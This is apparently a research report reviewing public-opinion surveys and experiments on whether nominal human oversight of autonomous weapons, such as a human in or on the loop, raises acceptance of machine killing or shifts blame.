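# Does Nominal Human Oversight Make Killing by Machines Acceptable to the Public?

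## What it means for a human to oversee a machine that kills

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire by themselves under human supervision. Countries use them because incoming attacks leave too little time for a human to respond. Militaries now also use artificial intelligence to find targets. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that American air strikes on Iran in 2026 relied on it. Legislators, technology companies and scholars who worry about such systems often propose the same safeguard, a human who approves or supervises what the machine does.

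Human oversight can give a person real power over who dies, or it can do little more than make a person nominally responsible for the machine's choice. Whether the public responds to that power or just to a person's presence is an empirical question. To ask it precisely, we first need to define some terms.

### One strike, four arrangements

In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) imagines a commander who sends a drone after a man in his thirties wearing a blue hat, inside a small square on the map. The commander could divide the work between people and software in several ways.

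With decision support, the software goes through the video and marks a man who fits the description. An analyst then checks the match, the commander decides whether to attack, and a pilot aims and fires. With a human in the loop, the drone finds the man, tracks him and lines up the shot, but cannot fire until a human authorises it. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks by itself while a human watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody authorises or supervises the drone's actions once it is running. In this report, "the approver" means the person who authorises or supervises the lethal decision.

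If the approver doesn't respond, perhaps because they looked away or the radio link dropped, the in-the-loop drone does nothing, whereas the on-the-loop drone kills the man. Both the on-the-loop and the out-of-the-loop drone are autonomous weapons under the definition above, since neither needs further input. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy uses the term just as broadly, according to *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. A survey respondent who hears "autonomous weapon" may therefore picture a supervised machine or an unsupervised one.

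The labels also depend on which task the loop covers. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot picks out a hostile aircraft on radar and launches the missile, which flies to a set volume of air, switches on its own radar and steers itself to the target. A human is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. Scharre and Horowitz therefore think it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. For a question about killing, the relevant task is the decision to attack a particular person.

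### Nominal oversight and meaningful human control

Even with a human in the loop, the approver's working conditions can limit her oversight. She may have only four seconds before the chance to fire passes. She may have a full minute but see only a box around a figure and a confidence score of 91 per cent. She may have good video but no training in reading it. Or she may see clearly that the hat is yellow but have orders to approve anything with a score above 90.

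In every version, the drone cannot fire unless she presses the button. She could always decline, but in the first three versions she has no good reason to decline this time rather than last time, and in the fourth she has a good reason but is not permitted to. Oversight is nominal when, as here, a human formally approves or supervises but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome.

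Some real systems come close. DiNapoli describes the US Army's C-RAM, a gun that detects and tracks incoming rockets, artillery and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. An operator certifies the target, but the window is so short that some critics consider the human to be out of the loop altogether. (C-RAM shoots at projectiles, so the moral stakes differ from those of a strike on a person.)

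Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a more general account that covers all high-risk AI. An effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. An approver without information or skill lacks the necessary knowledge, while one without authority lacks causal power and has only what they call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Time pressure first limits what the approver can know, and when the option to override lasts only a split second, it removes causal power too.

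The opposite of nominal oversight is usually called meaningful human control, which is control substantial enough to shape the outcome and ground responsibility. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. Its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), written for United Nations talks, warned that a person in or on the loop who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not have such control. A later Article 36 background paper (2016) builds the idea from two premises: people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a human who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding, is not exercising control.

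Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two necessary conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the commander would spare the man on seeing a child beside him, but the drone would fire anyway, tracking fails. Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person who helped design or operate the system and understands it well enough to answer for the outcome. If nobody who designed or operated the drone knew how it tells one hat from another, tracing fails.

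The exact requirements are still disputed, and much of the dispute is legal. *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control* notes that one state might require human approval of each action, another might require only that a human can veto it, and a third might consider the original programming sufficient control.

The term "in the loop" does not settle any of this, because it applies equally to the four-second approver and a well-informed one. DiNapoli complains that the term sets no minimum quality, so a person who is there to preserve a human job is as much in the loop as one who corrects errors. Writing about AI decision systems generally, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* to using the phrase to reassure people without evidence that the human has any effect.

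### Two hard cases

An approver might have enough time, clear video, proper training and full authority to refuse, yet approve 400 strikes in a year and refuse none. We can't tell from the count alone whether her oversight is worth anything, because the software may have sent her only good targets, or she may have stopped checking them. Its worth depends on what she would have done with a bad target. *Tracking* has the same structure. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains it as a counterfactual relation, in which the system's behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons. A fair test would add a bad target, such as a man in a yellow hat, to her queue and see whether the drone still fires.

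If it does, she had all four things on the list, so her oversight was bad rather than nominal. Sterz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They hold that causal power, knowledge and self-control are enough for moral responsibility, but that effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. On their account, an approver who cannot be bothered is ineffective but still morally responsible, so people who blame her are not mistaken.

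The case is less clear if her habit comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues allow that the carelessness people learn from a reliable machine may be a failure of either self-control or intention. The difference matters because, on their account, a person with poor intentions is responsible but a person without self-control is not.

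Suppose a commander confines a drone to one small square, twenty minutes and a narrow description of the target, then launches it and does not watch. She is out of the loop, but she has already decided much about who can die. Article 36 reasons that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer running time make a weapon's effects less predictable and so reduce human control. By the same reasoning, her limits on area and time add some control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes this control by design from the ability to terminate an engagement. DiNapoli accepts control during design and testing, during operation, or through supervision, with less of one requiring more of another.

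Not everyone would say she has meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines it as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene, and she plainly does not have that. She does have some coarse control, because she decides in advance what kind of person the drone may attack, but she cannot protect a stranger who walks into the square at minute twelve wearing a blue hat.

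By contrast, the four-second approver is present at every death but influences almost none of them. People who care about control should be more comfortable with the commander, at least when her limits are tight, while those who care about presence should prefer the approver.

### How researchers measure acceptance and blame

Much of the experimental evidence on public attitudes comes from vignette studies. Researchers write versions of a short story that differ in one element, such as whether a human approved the shot, and give each respondent one version. Assigning the versions at random should make the groups alike in their politics and their feelings about war. If their average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the changed element caused the difference.

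In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, researchers assigned each of 999 Americans one of five versions of a scenario in which a commander in a UN-mandated counterinsurgency operation chooses between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. The versions differed in the risk that each drone would hit the wrong target and in who would be held responsible for civilian deaths. Respondents then said which drone they preferred.

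Studying blame requires a bad outcome, so *In the loop, out of sync* describes a hospital patient who dies after an AI triage system misclassifies them. In one experiment, 260 participants read a version with a human in, on or out of the loop, and rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. A second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the arrangement met the tracking and tracing conditions. This addition is important because it varies the substance of control separately from the human's formal position.

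Having participants rate several agents also matters, because who is at fault depends on what went wrong. In DiNapoli's example, if the commander's description was loose enough to fit several men, the fault lies mainly with her and her intelligence staff. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the fault may lie with the people who built and tested it. A study in which participants rate only the operator cannot show how much they blame anyone else.

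"Acceptance" and "blame" each need a narrow meaning, since the same person can answer closely related questions differently. Acceptance is a respondent's judgment that a system or strike is appropriate, or a stated preference for it over an alternative. These two can differ, as a pacifist may prefer a remote-controlled drone to an autonomous one and think both abhorrent. Someone can also trust a drone to hit its target and still oppose the strike because she opposes the war. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative American sample that separately measure support for the use of force, trust in a system's reliability, interpersonal trust, and blame of the drone operator after a mistake kills civilians.

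Blame is a respondent's judgment of how much an agent is at fault for a harm. An overseer's own sense of having caused the harm is different, and is closer to what *Don't blame me* (2026) examines among participants who oversaw a drone that crashed.

Wording and setting can distort all of these. A 2016 post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, points out that a question about autonomous weapons mixes views on autonomy with views on weapons. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* adds that experimenters often make the targets "terrorists", which may inflate approval. Random assignment helps researchers compare versions, since everyone reads about the same terrorists, but it does not show how much people would approve in other wars.

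Surveys without random assignment require more careful interpretation. Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". In the lethal human-in-the-loop item, AI suggests attack options during combat, while in the fully autonomous item, a defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention. The first item includes no mention of human approval. The two items also differ in both the machine's task and the human's role, so either difference could explain a gap between their ratings.

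### Four claims

The question whether nominal oversight makes killing by machines acceptable breaks into four claims, which call for different evidence.

| Claim | What it states | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Adding a human approver or supervisor raises public acceptance of a lethal machine | Vignettes that vary the human's role and ask about the strike or the system |
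| Blame | Adding a human approver or supervisor moves blame onto that person | Vignettes in which a strike goes wrong and respondents rate each agent's fault |
| Insensitivity | These effects shrink little or not at all when the human's real control shrinks | Vignettes that vary presence and control separately |
| Outcome | Human approvers, as actually employed, change few lethal decisions | Operational records, backed by simulations of the approver's task |

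The conclusion that oversight satisfies moral intuitions more than it changes results requires the insensitivity claim, the outcome claim and at least one of the acceptance and blame claims. If the acceptance and blame claims are both false, the human's presence satisfies no intuition that these studies can detect. If the outcome claim is false, approvers do change who dies, and the public's comfort has some basis. But if the other three claims hold in that case, the public is right only by luck.

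Insensitivity is the easiest of the four to assume without evidence. A respondent who reads only that "a human approved the strike" may well picture a careful officer with good video and time to think. If she then finds the strike acceptable, her answer reflects her view of that officer. To learn what she thinks of the four-second approver, a researcher has to tell her about the four seconds and ask again. When people blame an approver who could hardly have acted otherwise, that approver is in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a position in which a person absorbs blame for a system that person hardly controls.

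## Whether a human in the decision raises public acceptance

If the acceptance claim is true, people should rate the same lethal machine as more acceptable when a human approves or supervises its decisions than when nobody does. The results of surveys and experiments mostly fit this prediction, but the differences are modest, and most of the studies vary something else along with the human's role.

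### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

The broadest evidence comes from a survey by Jungherr and colleagues. Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, Ipsos questioned 1,000 adult internet users in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Everyone used the seven-point scale to rate the same six military uses of AI, three of which involve lethal force. In both the lethal and the non-lethal set, Jungherr and colleagues intended one item to represent decision support, one a human in the loop and one full autonomy.

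| Intended level | Non-lethal use | Mean | Lethal use | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | AI studies satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.27 | AI picks out possible targets for later air strikes | 5.05 |
| Human in the loop | AI studies combat information and recommends safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | AI suggests ways to attack during combat, using live data | 4.92 |
| Autonomous | AI controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | An AI defence system finds and destroys enemy units with no human intervening | 4.51 |

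These means are averages of the nine country means, so each country counts equally. Among the lethal uses, support falls by 0.13 points from picking targets to suggesting attacks, and by another 0.42 points from there to the autonomous defence system. Among the non-lethal uses, support falls by only 0.06 points at the last step, and it rises slightly in Italy, Spain, Taiwan and China. The autonomous defence system is the least popular of the six uses in every country.

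| Country | Picks targets | Suggests attacks | Autonomous defence | Fall at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 0.65 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 0.56 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 0.52 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 0.51 |
| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 0.42 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 0.36 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 0.28 |
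| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 0.25 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 0.22 |

The fall is consistent but not large. It averages 0.42 points, about a quarter of the standard deviation of ratings for the autonomous system within a typical country (about 1.7 points). People also disagree more about the autonomous system than about attack suggestions, with a wider spread of ratings in all nine countries. Comparing levels between countries is riskier than comparing items within one, because people in different countries may use the scale differently.

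The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, not the 3.5 that Jungherr and colleagues give when they report that every mean lies above the midpoint. They seem to use 4 themselves a page later, when they describe Britain's 3.89 as below the midpoint. Of the 54 country means, 53 are on the favourable side of 4, and the exception is Britain's rating of the autonomous system. The margin of error for that rating reaches just past 4, so the British public looks evenly split rather than opposed.

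The averages probably overstate acceptance of military AI somewhat. Respondents could answer that they were unable to judge, and 1,097 of the 9,000 rated none of the six uses. People with stronger principled objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to rate none. In France, only 674 of 1,000 respondents rated the autonomous defence system.

The same respondents also rated their agreement that machines should never decide matters of life and death without human control. Agreement averaged 6.0 out of 7 across the nine countries and exceeded 6 in all seven Western ones. Yet they gave a machine that destroys enemy units by itself an average rating of 4.5. Italians, for instance, averaged 6.14 on the principle and 4.65 on the machine.

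Some respondents may have pictured "enemy units" as drones or empty vehicles. Others may hold the principle firmly but make exceptions when they are useful. Either way, a survey that asked only about the principle would badly overestimate resistance to using the machine.

A statistical model of the ratings suggests much the same. Holding other attitudes, age, education and gender constant, a respondent one standard deviation more opposed in principle to lethal autonomy rated the autonomous system about 0.17 points lower, while one who believed one standard deviation more strongly that AI benefits society rated it 0.74 points higher. When Jungherr and colleagues averaged support across all six uses, principled opposition had almost no association with it. These are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if someone's view of AI changed. But they suggest that the missing human is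 one of several considerations, and that general enthusiasm for AI matters more.

### What else changes between the items

Jungherr and colleagues interpret the drop at full autonomy as evidence that people care about human control over lethal force. They may well be right, but the items can't establish it.

The item that stands for a human in the loop describes decision support, since the machine only suggests ways to attack. None of the six items describes a weapon that finds a target, lines up the shot and waits for approval, or one that fires by itself while a supervisor watches. The survey therefore contains no rating of a lethal machine that needs a human's approval, which is what the acceptance claim is about.

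The machine's task changes along with the human's role, from proposing violence to carrying it out. This should lower support even if an officer approved every shot, because a suggestion is easier to accept than the use of force. The purpose also changes from attack to defence, which should raise support. Jungherr and colleagues call the defensive wording conservative and expect that an offensive system would have shown a stronger link with principled opposition. Because the changes in task and purpose should have opposite effects of unknown size, the 0.42-point fall could be larger or smaller than the true effect of removing the human.

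The first two lethal items give a rough idea of how much such details can matter. Neither states what the human does, but support still falls from the first to the second. In Finland the drop is 0.35 points, almost as large as the 0.36-point drop when the machine becomes autonomous. Finns' lower support for attack suggestions was therefore not a response to being told that the human had been removed.

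The contrast between lethal and non-lethal uses has a similar problem. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that removing real-time oversight matters especially when AI is linked to lethal force. But only the lethal survey item states that no human intervenes. The non-lethal item describes an AI system controlling drones that disrupt communications, and a respondent could easily imagine an operator supervising them. The survey therefore cannot show whether support falls further for the lethal machine because it kills or because its description explicitly rules out human intervention.

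A better comparison would be to describe the same defence system to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that no human intervenes and the other that an officer approves each shot.

Polls that ask only about autonomous weapons are even further from this design, although people often cite them as proof that the public wants a human in charge. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* reports the best-known one, a 2018 poll of 18,795 people. The question described weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike existing drones, for which humans do both. Sixty-one per cent opposed the autonomous weapons and 22 per cent supported them.

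That result shows that autonomous weapons were unpopular when pollsters described them this way. It doesn't show that involving a human would have made them popular, because the answers concern only autonomous weapons. Some of the 61 per cent presumably dislike piloted drones too, and we would need to know how many to estimate the effect of the human.

How the weapon is described matters a good deal. In China, 60 per cent opposed autonomous weapons in the 2018 poll, but in 2026 the average Chinese rating of the autonomous defence system was 4.98, well on the favourable side. In Italy, 58 per cent were opposed in 2018, and the 2026 average was 4.65. The two surveys used different samples and answer formats, and several years of war and AI news came between them, so the wording can't explain the whole difference. Still, "defence system" and "lethal autonomous weapons" would probably draw different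 reactions even on the same day.

### Human control on a limited budget

People can tell a pollster that human control, reliability, accuracy and national self-sufficiency are all important without having to choose among them. In 2023, researchers in Australia forced that choice by asking 1,980 people, a sample chosen to resemble the adult population, to improve two military machines on a budget that covered only about a quarter of the available options.

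Before they began, 54 per cent of participants said they supported autonomous systems that can select and attack targets, and 33 per cent said they did not.

One of the machines was a bomb-dropping drone that, in its basic form, found and struck targets by itself. Participants read that it had hit the intended target in 98 per cent of cases. They could then spend their budget on seven extra features. Twenty-eight per cent bought human-assisted decision making. More people bought video recordings of the bombings (40 per cent), an emergency communication system (39 per cent) and additional battery power (32 per cent), while fewer bought a clasp for spreading seeds (18 per cent).

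People who disliked autonomous weapons did not reliably pay for a human. The researchers used a statistical method to sort participants into three groups with similar patterns of choices:

| Share of participants | Bought human-assisted decisions | Had said they supported autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0% | 59% |
| 23% | 44% | 49% |
| 19% | 99% | 45% |

Participants who wanted a human were less likely to support autonomous systems, but the relationship was weak. The figures imply that about half of those who had not expressed support for autonomous systems (some of them undecided rather than opposed) fell into the group in which nobody bought human assistance, compared with a little over 60 per cent of supporters. So a person's answer to the direct question was a poor guide to what she would give up to put a human in the decision.

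The other machine was a mine-clearing submarine, which posed much less danger to people. It detonated a mine by itself when its confidence that it had found one was at least 99 per cent. Participants could add human control in steps. Thirty-one per cent left the submarine fully autonomous, and 61 per cent required human approval only when its confidence was below 99 per cent. Just 7 per cent wanted a human to approve every detonation, including 1 per cent who also wanted hourly monitoring. Most people therefore wanted a human only for the doubtful cases, which is a more specific preference than the phrase "human in the loop" usually conveys.

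These results count against the view that the public puts human control above everything else. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a human in the decision raises acceptance. Participants were improving a drone, not deciding whether it should exist, so their choices show priorities rather than acceptance. Someone who bought a battery might still have found the drone more acceptable with a human approver if the approver had been free. A cheaper human or a more expensive battery could also have changed the ranking. And, at least on paper, a drone that already hits the right target 98 per cent of the time leaves a human few errors to catch.

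### Remote control against autonomy

If the human's involvement matters in itself, people should prefer a weapon that a human operates remotely to an autonomous one that causes the same casualties. Researchers in Japan tested this in June 2022. They collected 1,200 online responses and kept the 445 that passed their checks on attention and understanding.

Respondents imagined leading Country A in a battle in a city in Country B. If they sent soldiers, the casualties would be 10 of their own combatants, 100 enemy combatants and 100 enemy civilians. If they sent autonomous weapons, there would be no casualties on their own side and 100 in total on the enemy side. In a second scenario, the weapons were remote-controlled instead of autonomous. In a third, they were autonomous again, but Japan was the country at war. Every respondent answered all three.

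| Scenario | Would use the weapon | Would not | Hard to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, unnamed country | 48.8% | 24.0% | 27.2% |
| Remote-controlled weapons, unnamed country | 57.1% | 20.7% | 22.2% |
| Autonomous weapons, Japan | 58.4% | 19.8% | 21.8% |

Remote control was ahead by about eight percentage points, which the researchers reported as not statistically significant. That verdict looks too cautious. If two separate groups of 445 people had given these answers, chance alone would produce a gap this wide only a little more than one time in a hundred. The same people answered both questions, so the proper test depends on how many of them switched in each direction. That test would make the gap look more reliable, unless people who accepted one weapon were unusually likely to reject the other. The safest reading is that these respondents modestly preferred remote control,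 and that the study does not show they had no preference.

The scenarios fixed the number of casualties, which makes it less likely that respondents favoured the human-operated weapon simply because they expected it to hit fewer bystanders. That expectation could explain the preference in a survey without casualty figures, since *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* found that information about targeting risks affects how people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China judge autonomous weapons. Respondents may still have doubted the numbers they were given.

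Naming Japan as the country at war raised respondents' support for autonomous weapons by nearly ten points, slightly more than having a human operate the weapons by remote control did.

The comparison also differs from the one in the acceptance claim. With remote control, a human controls the whole attack, whereas an approver only says yes or no to a machine's choice. People may prefer having a pilot but be indifferent to having an approver. The study of 999 Americans described in the previous section has the same limitation, since it also compared a remote-controlled drone with an autonomous one.

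### Machines that advise or assist

Research on other kinds of decision comes closer to separating these roles. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military. People consistently disliked leaving moral decisions to machines, even when the decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray tried three ways to reduce this aversion, including limiting the machine to advising a human. They concluded that some showed promise but that the aversion was hard to eliminate.

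*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a broader review of 251 studies of public attitudes, found that people tend to be more supportive of AI that adds to human capacity than of AI that seems to replace human judgment. This is only suggestive evidence that keeping a human in the decision makes weapons more acceptable, because the review's examples of AI that assists people are often from medical diagnosis, while its examples of AI that draws suspicion are often from security or surveillance. People may be reacting to the setting as much as to how the work is divided between human and machine.

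Some people would not be satisfied with any such division. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022 and about as many in the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. For a range of non-lethal decisions, respondents could choose a human alone, a human with AI assistance, an AI with possible human intervention, or an AI alone. Support for leaving the decision entirely to humans rose from 18 to 26 per cent between the two surveys.

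That quarter of respondents would still prefer no machine to one supervised by a human. If a similar group exists for lethal decisions, adding a human approver might make a weapon less objectionable to them without making it acceptable. A survey with only "support" and "oppose" as answers would miss this change, and a survey in which respondents choose the better of two weapons would overstate it.

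### An experiment that varies the oversight

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), a trial registered in May 2026, comes closest to testing the acceptance claim directly. The registration describes a planned sample of about 1,500 American adults, with fieldwork scheduled for the second half of that month, but contains no results.

The plan randomly assigns each participant to one of four versions. Half read about autonomous weapons and half about AI judges. Within each half, some read about an AI that decides with no human involved in real time, and others about an AI whose every decision a human authorises or can override. The weapons versions describe the same kind of machine with and without a human, a comparison the nine-country survey lacks. The judge versions can show whether any benefit from oversight is specific to killing or applies to grave decisions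 in general.

Participants first choose between the existing system, in which humans decide, and the AI system, with no stated difference in results. They then consider gains of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent from the AI system in military success, civilian protection and cost in turn. Anyone who still refuses the AI sees larger gains, up to 100 per cent. The gain at which a participant switches measures her reluctance to choose the AI. Some people will refuse every improvement on every measure, and Chan and Kurtis plan to count them separately.

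This is more informative than a single rating. Suppose participants accept the unsupervised weapon only if it protects civilians 20 per cent better than humans do, but accept the supervised one at 5 per cent. Oversight would then be worth 15 percentage points of civilian protection to them. Or suppose oversight leaves the typical switching point unchanged but halves the number who always refuse. Its main effect would then be on people with a categorical objection, who might be answering a different question from everyone else.

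The study also includes a donation task. The researchers have set aside $100 for Stop Killer Robots, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, and participants in the weapons versions can cancel, halve, keep, increase or double the donation. Keeping it unchanged earns the largest bonus, so anyone who wants to send the campaign more must accept a smaller one. But only one participant's choice, picked at random at the end, takes effect. With 1,500 participants, acting on principle costs each person well under a cent on average. The task may still encourage people to take the question seriously, but it barely tests whether they would give up money for their views.

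If the acceptance claim is true, participants who read about the supervised weapon should accept it more often at equal performance, switch at smaller improvements, refuse outright less often and give less to the campaign. With 375 participants per version, the study has the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of roughly ten percentage points in acceptance. It could therefore miss an effect the size of the eight-point gap in Japan, so a null result would not rule out a modest benefit.

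The supervised versions cover both a human who must authorise each decision and one who can only override it, which will limit what even a clear result can establish. Participants may picture whichever they find more reassuring, although only a weapon that needs authorisation does not fire when the human does nothing.

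## Why the human's presence matters to people

A human approver could reassure people in at least three ways. She may catch the machine's mistakes, such as mistaking a yellow hat for a blue one. She may have to answer for the strike if it kills the wrong man. Or people may hold a moral rule that only humans may decide to kill, so her decision matters to them even if she makes the strike no more accurate and never answers for it.

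One person can care about all of these, but each motive on its own predicts a different reaction to news about the machine.

| What people want from the human | If they learn that the machine alone makes fewer mistakes | If they learn that an officer will answer for the strike but the machine picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | They should prefer the machine | Nothing should change |
| Accountability | Nothing should change | They should object less to the machine |
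| A human decision to kill | Nothing should change | Nothing should change |

Someone may hold the moral rule and still set it aside to spare enough civilians, which complicates the test. She would react to a large gain in accuracy much as a person without the rule would. It therefore matters how large a gain people need before they accept removing the human.

### Two drones over a village in Nigeria

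Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested both kinds of news in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, the experiment with 999 Americans introduced above. In June 2022, participants read that the UN-mandated force had intelligence about a suspected training camp for Boko Haram insurgents in a Nigerian village. They had to pick either a remote-controlled drone, with a pilot choosing the target, or an autonomous drone, with a computer program choosing it, even if they wanted neither. Everyone read that either drone would keep UN troops out of danger but might hit civilians mistaken for insurgents.

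The five versions differed in what else participants read.

| Version | Additional information | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 7% |
| Equal risk | Both drones are equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents | about 13% |
| Equal risk and responsibility | The same, and officers will answer for unlawful civilian deaths | about 16% |
| Unequal risk | The remote-controlled drone is modestly more likely to make this mistake | about 61% |
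| Highly unequal risk | The remote-controlled drone is much more likely to make this mistake | about 66% |

The percentages after the first are estimates calculated from the odds ratios that Rosendorf and colleagues report. The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who chose the remote-controlled one. In the unequal-risk group, the odds were 10.24 times as high as in the equal-risk group, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Increasing the autonomous drone's advantage further had no significant additional effect (odds ratio 1.241).

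When the drones were equally risky for civilians, about 87 per cent of participants chose the pilot, but most chose the machine when it was somewhat safer. This is strong evidence that accuracy matters. The equal-risk result also shows that accuracy isn't all that matters, because people who cared only about mistakes would have had no reason to favour either drone and should have split about evenly.

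People might prefer a pilot in the control version because they assume that autonomous drones make more mistakes. To test this, Rosendorf and colleagues gave the control version to 300 other Americans and asked them to estimate the risks. On average, they put the risk of misidentifying a target at around 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. Respondents who rated the autonomous drone's accuracy more highly were more likely to choose it, with the odds rising by 3.6 per cent for each percentage point of difference.

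By that figure, closing the 18-point gap should multiply the odds by about 1.9. Telling participants in the main experiment that the risks were equal multiplied them by 2.0, though this result is less secure than the tenfold one because it did not hold up when the researchers left out people who misremembered the stated risk. But doubling the odds raises support for the autonomous drone only from 7 to about 13 per cent.

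People expect more mistakes from the machine, but that expectation seems to account for only a small part of their preference for a pilot. Rosendorf and colleagues, however, suggest that it could be one of the main reasons for the aversion. They may be right if many participants in the equal-risk group didn't believe what they had read. Someone can accept that two drones had the same record in previous operations and still expect the pilot to do better in an unfamiliar village.

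People outside the United States also respond to accuracy. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a four-country experiment that the same three researchers later ran with Anja Dahlmann. Information about targeting risks had similar effects in every country, although Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This makes it less likely that Americans accepted the autonomous drone in the Nigerian scenario only because it was hunting insurgents.

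### An officer who answers but does not choose

A human approver normally both makes the decision and answers for it. In the Nigerian scenario, participants read that officers had a duty to minimise the risk to civilians and would have to answer for any unlawful deaths, but the autonomous drone's program still chose the target. If people want a human in the decision mainly so that someone is accountable, mentioning these officers should have made the autonomous drone more popular.

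It had no significant effect. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone were 1.219 times as high as in the plain equal-risk version, but if there were no real effect, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance nearly half the time (p = 0.484). The researchers repeated the comparison in a separate survey with a larger sample and again found no significant effect.

This suggests that people who dislike autonomous weapons want more than an accountable officer somewhere in the chain of command. But it doesn't show that accountability is unimportant to them, partly because the estimate is imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval implied by the p-value is roughly 0.7 to 2.1, so the main experiment could easily have missed a rise in support from 13 to 20 per cent.

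A more serious problem is that mentioning the officers may not have changed what people believed. In the separate survey of 1,037 Americans, mentioning them had no significant effect on how participants compared the two drones on legal accountability or moral responsibility, possibly because the officers answered for the strike whichever drone the commander sent. Mentioning them would then increase perceived accountability for both drones' strikes and leave the gap unchanged. It would also have told participants nothing new if they already assumed that officers answer for drone strikes.

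Two other findings, which do not depend on that wording, also count against the accountability explanation. In the same survey, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55 per cent thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. Yet people who saw these problems were no less likely than others to choose the autonomous drone. When participants in the main experiment's control group explained their choice in their own words, only 8 out of 216 raised concerns about responsibility. Many people seem to recognise the problem when asked about it, but it rarely guides their choice of drone.

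Participants made that choice before anyone in the story had died. They might care much more about finding someone to blame after a strike had killed a family. The experiment also had no version in which an accountable human approved the machine's target, so it can't show whether accountability reassures people more when the human also has some control.

### The reasons people give

Accuracy had by far the largest effect in the drone experiment, but it is much less prominent among the reasons people give for opposing autonomous weapons in general. Rosendorf and colleagues cite a 2020 Ipsos survey in which 66 per cent of opponents agreed that letting machines make lethal decisions would cross a moral line. About 53 per cent agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent were worried about technical malfunctions.

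In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans whether they supported autonomous weapons and had them write down why. She presented the answers at United Nations talks as a consultant to Article 36, and later described them in an article for Good Authority.

A majority opposed the weapons. When Carpenter sorted their comments by theme, three of the four most common were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". Many opponents wrote that a human must remain in the loop. Some worried about hacking, malfunctions or a future tyrant, and others found the idea creepy or sick. Very few mentioned a robot uprising. Supporters mostly wrote about protecting American troops and national security, and few mentioned foreign civilians.

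These comments show that many opponents think about autonomous weapons in moral terms, but it is less clear whether they hold a moral rule against machines deciding to kill. Worry about civilians concerns outcomes, so a more accurate machine could relieve it. One opponent wrote that the problems that arise in war "require human reasoning", which may just mean that humans reason better. Better target recognition would not answer another opponent's objection that killing should be subject to conscience, which machines lack.

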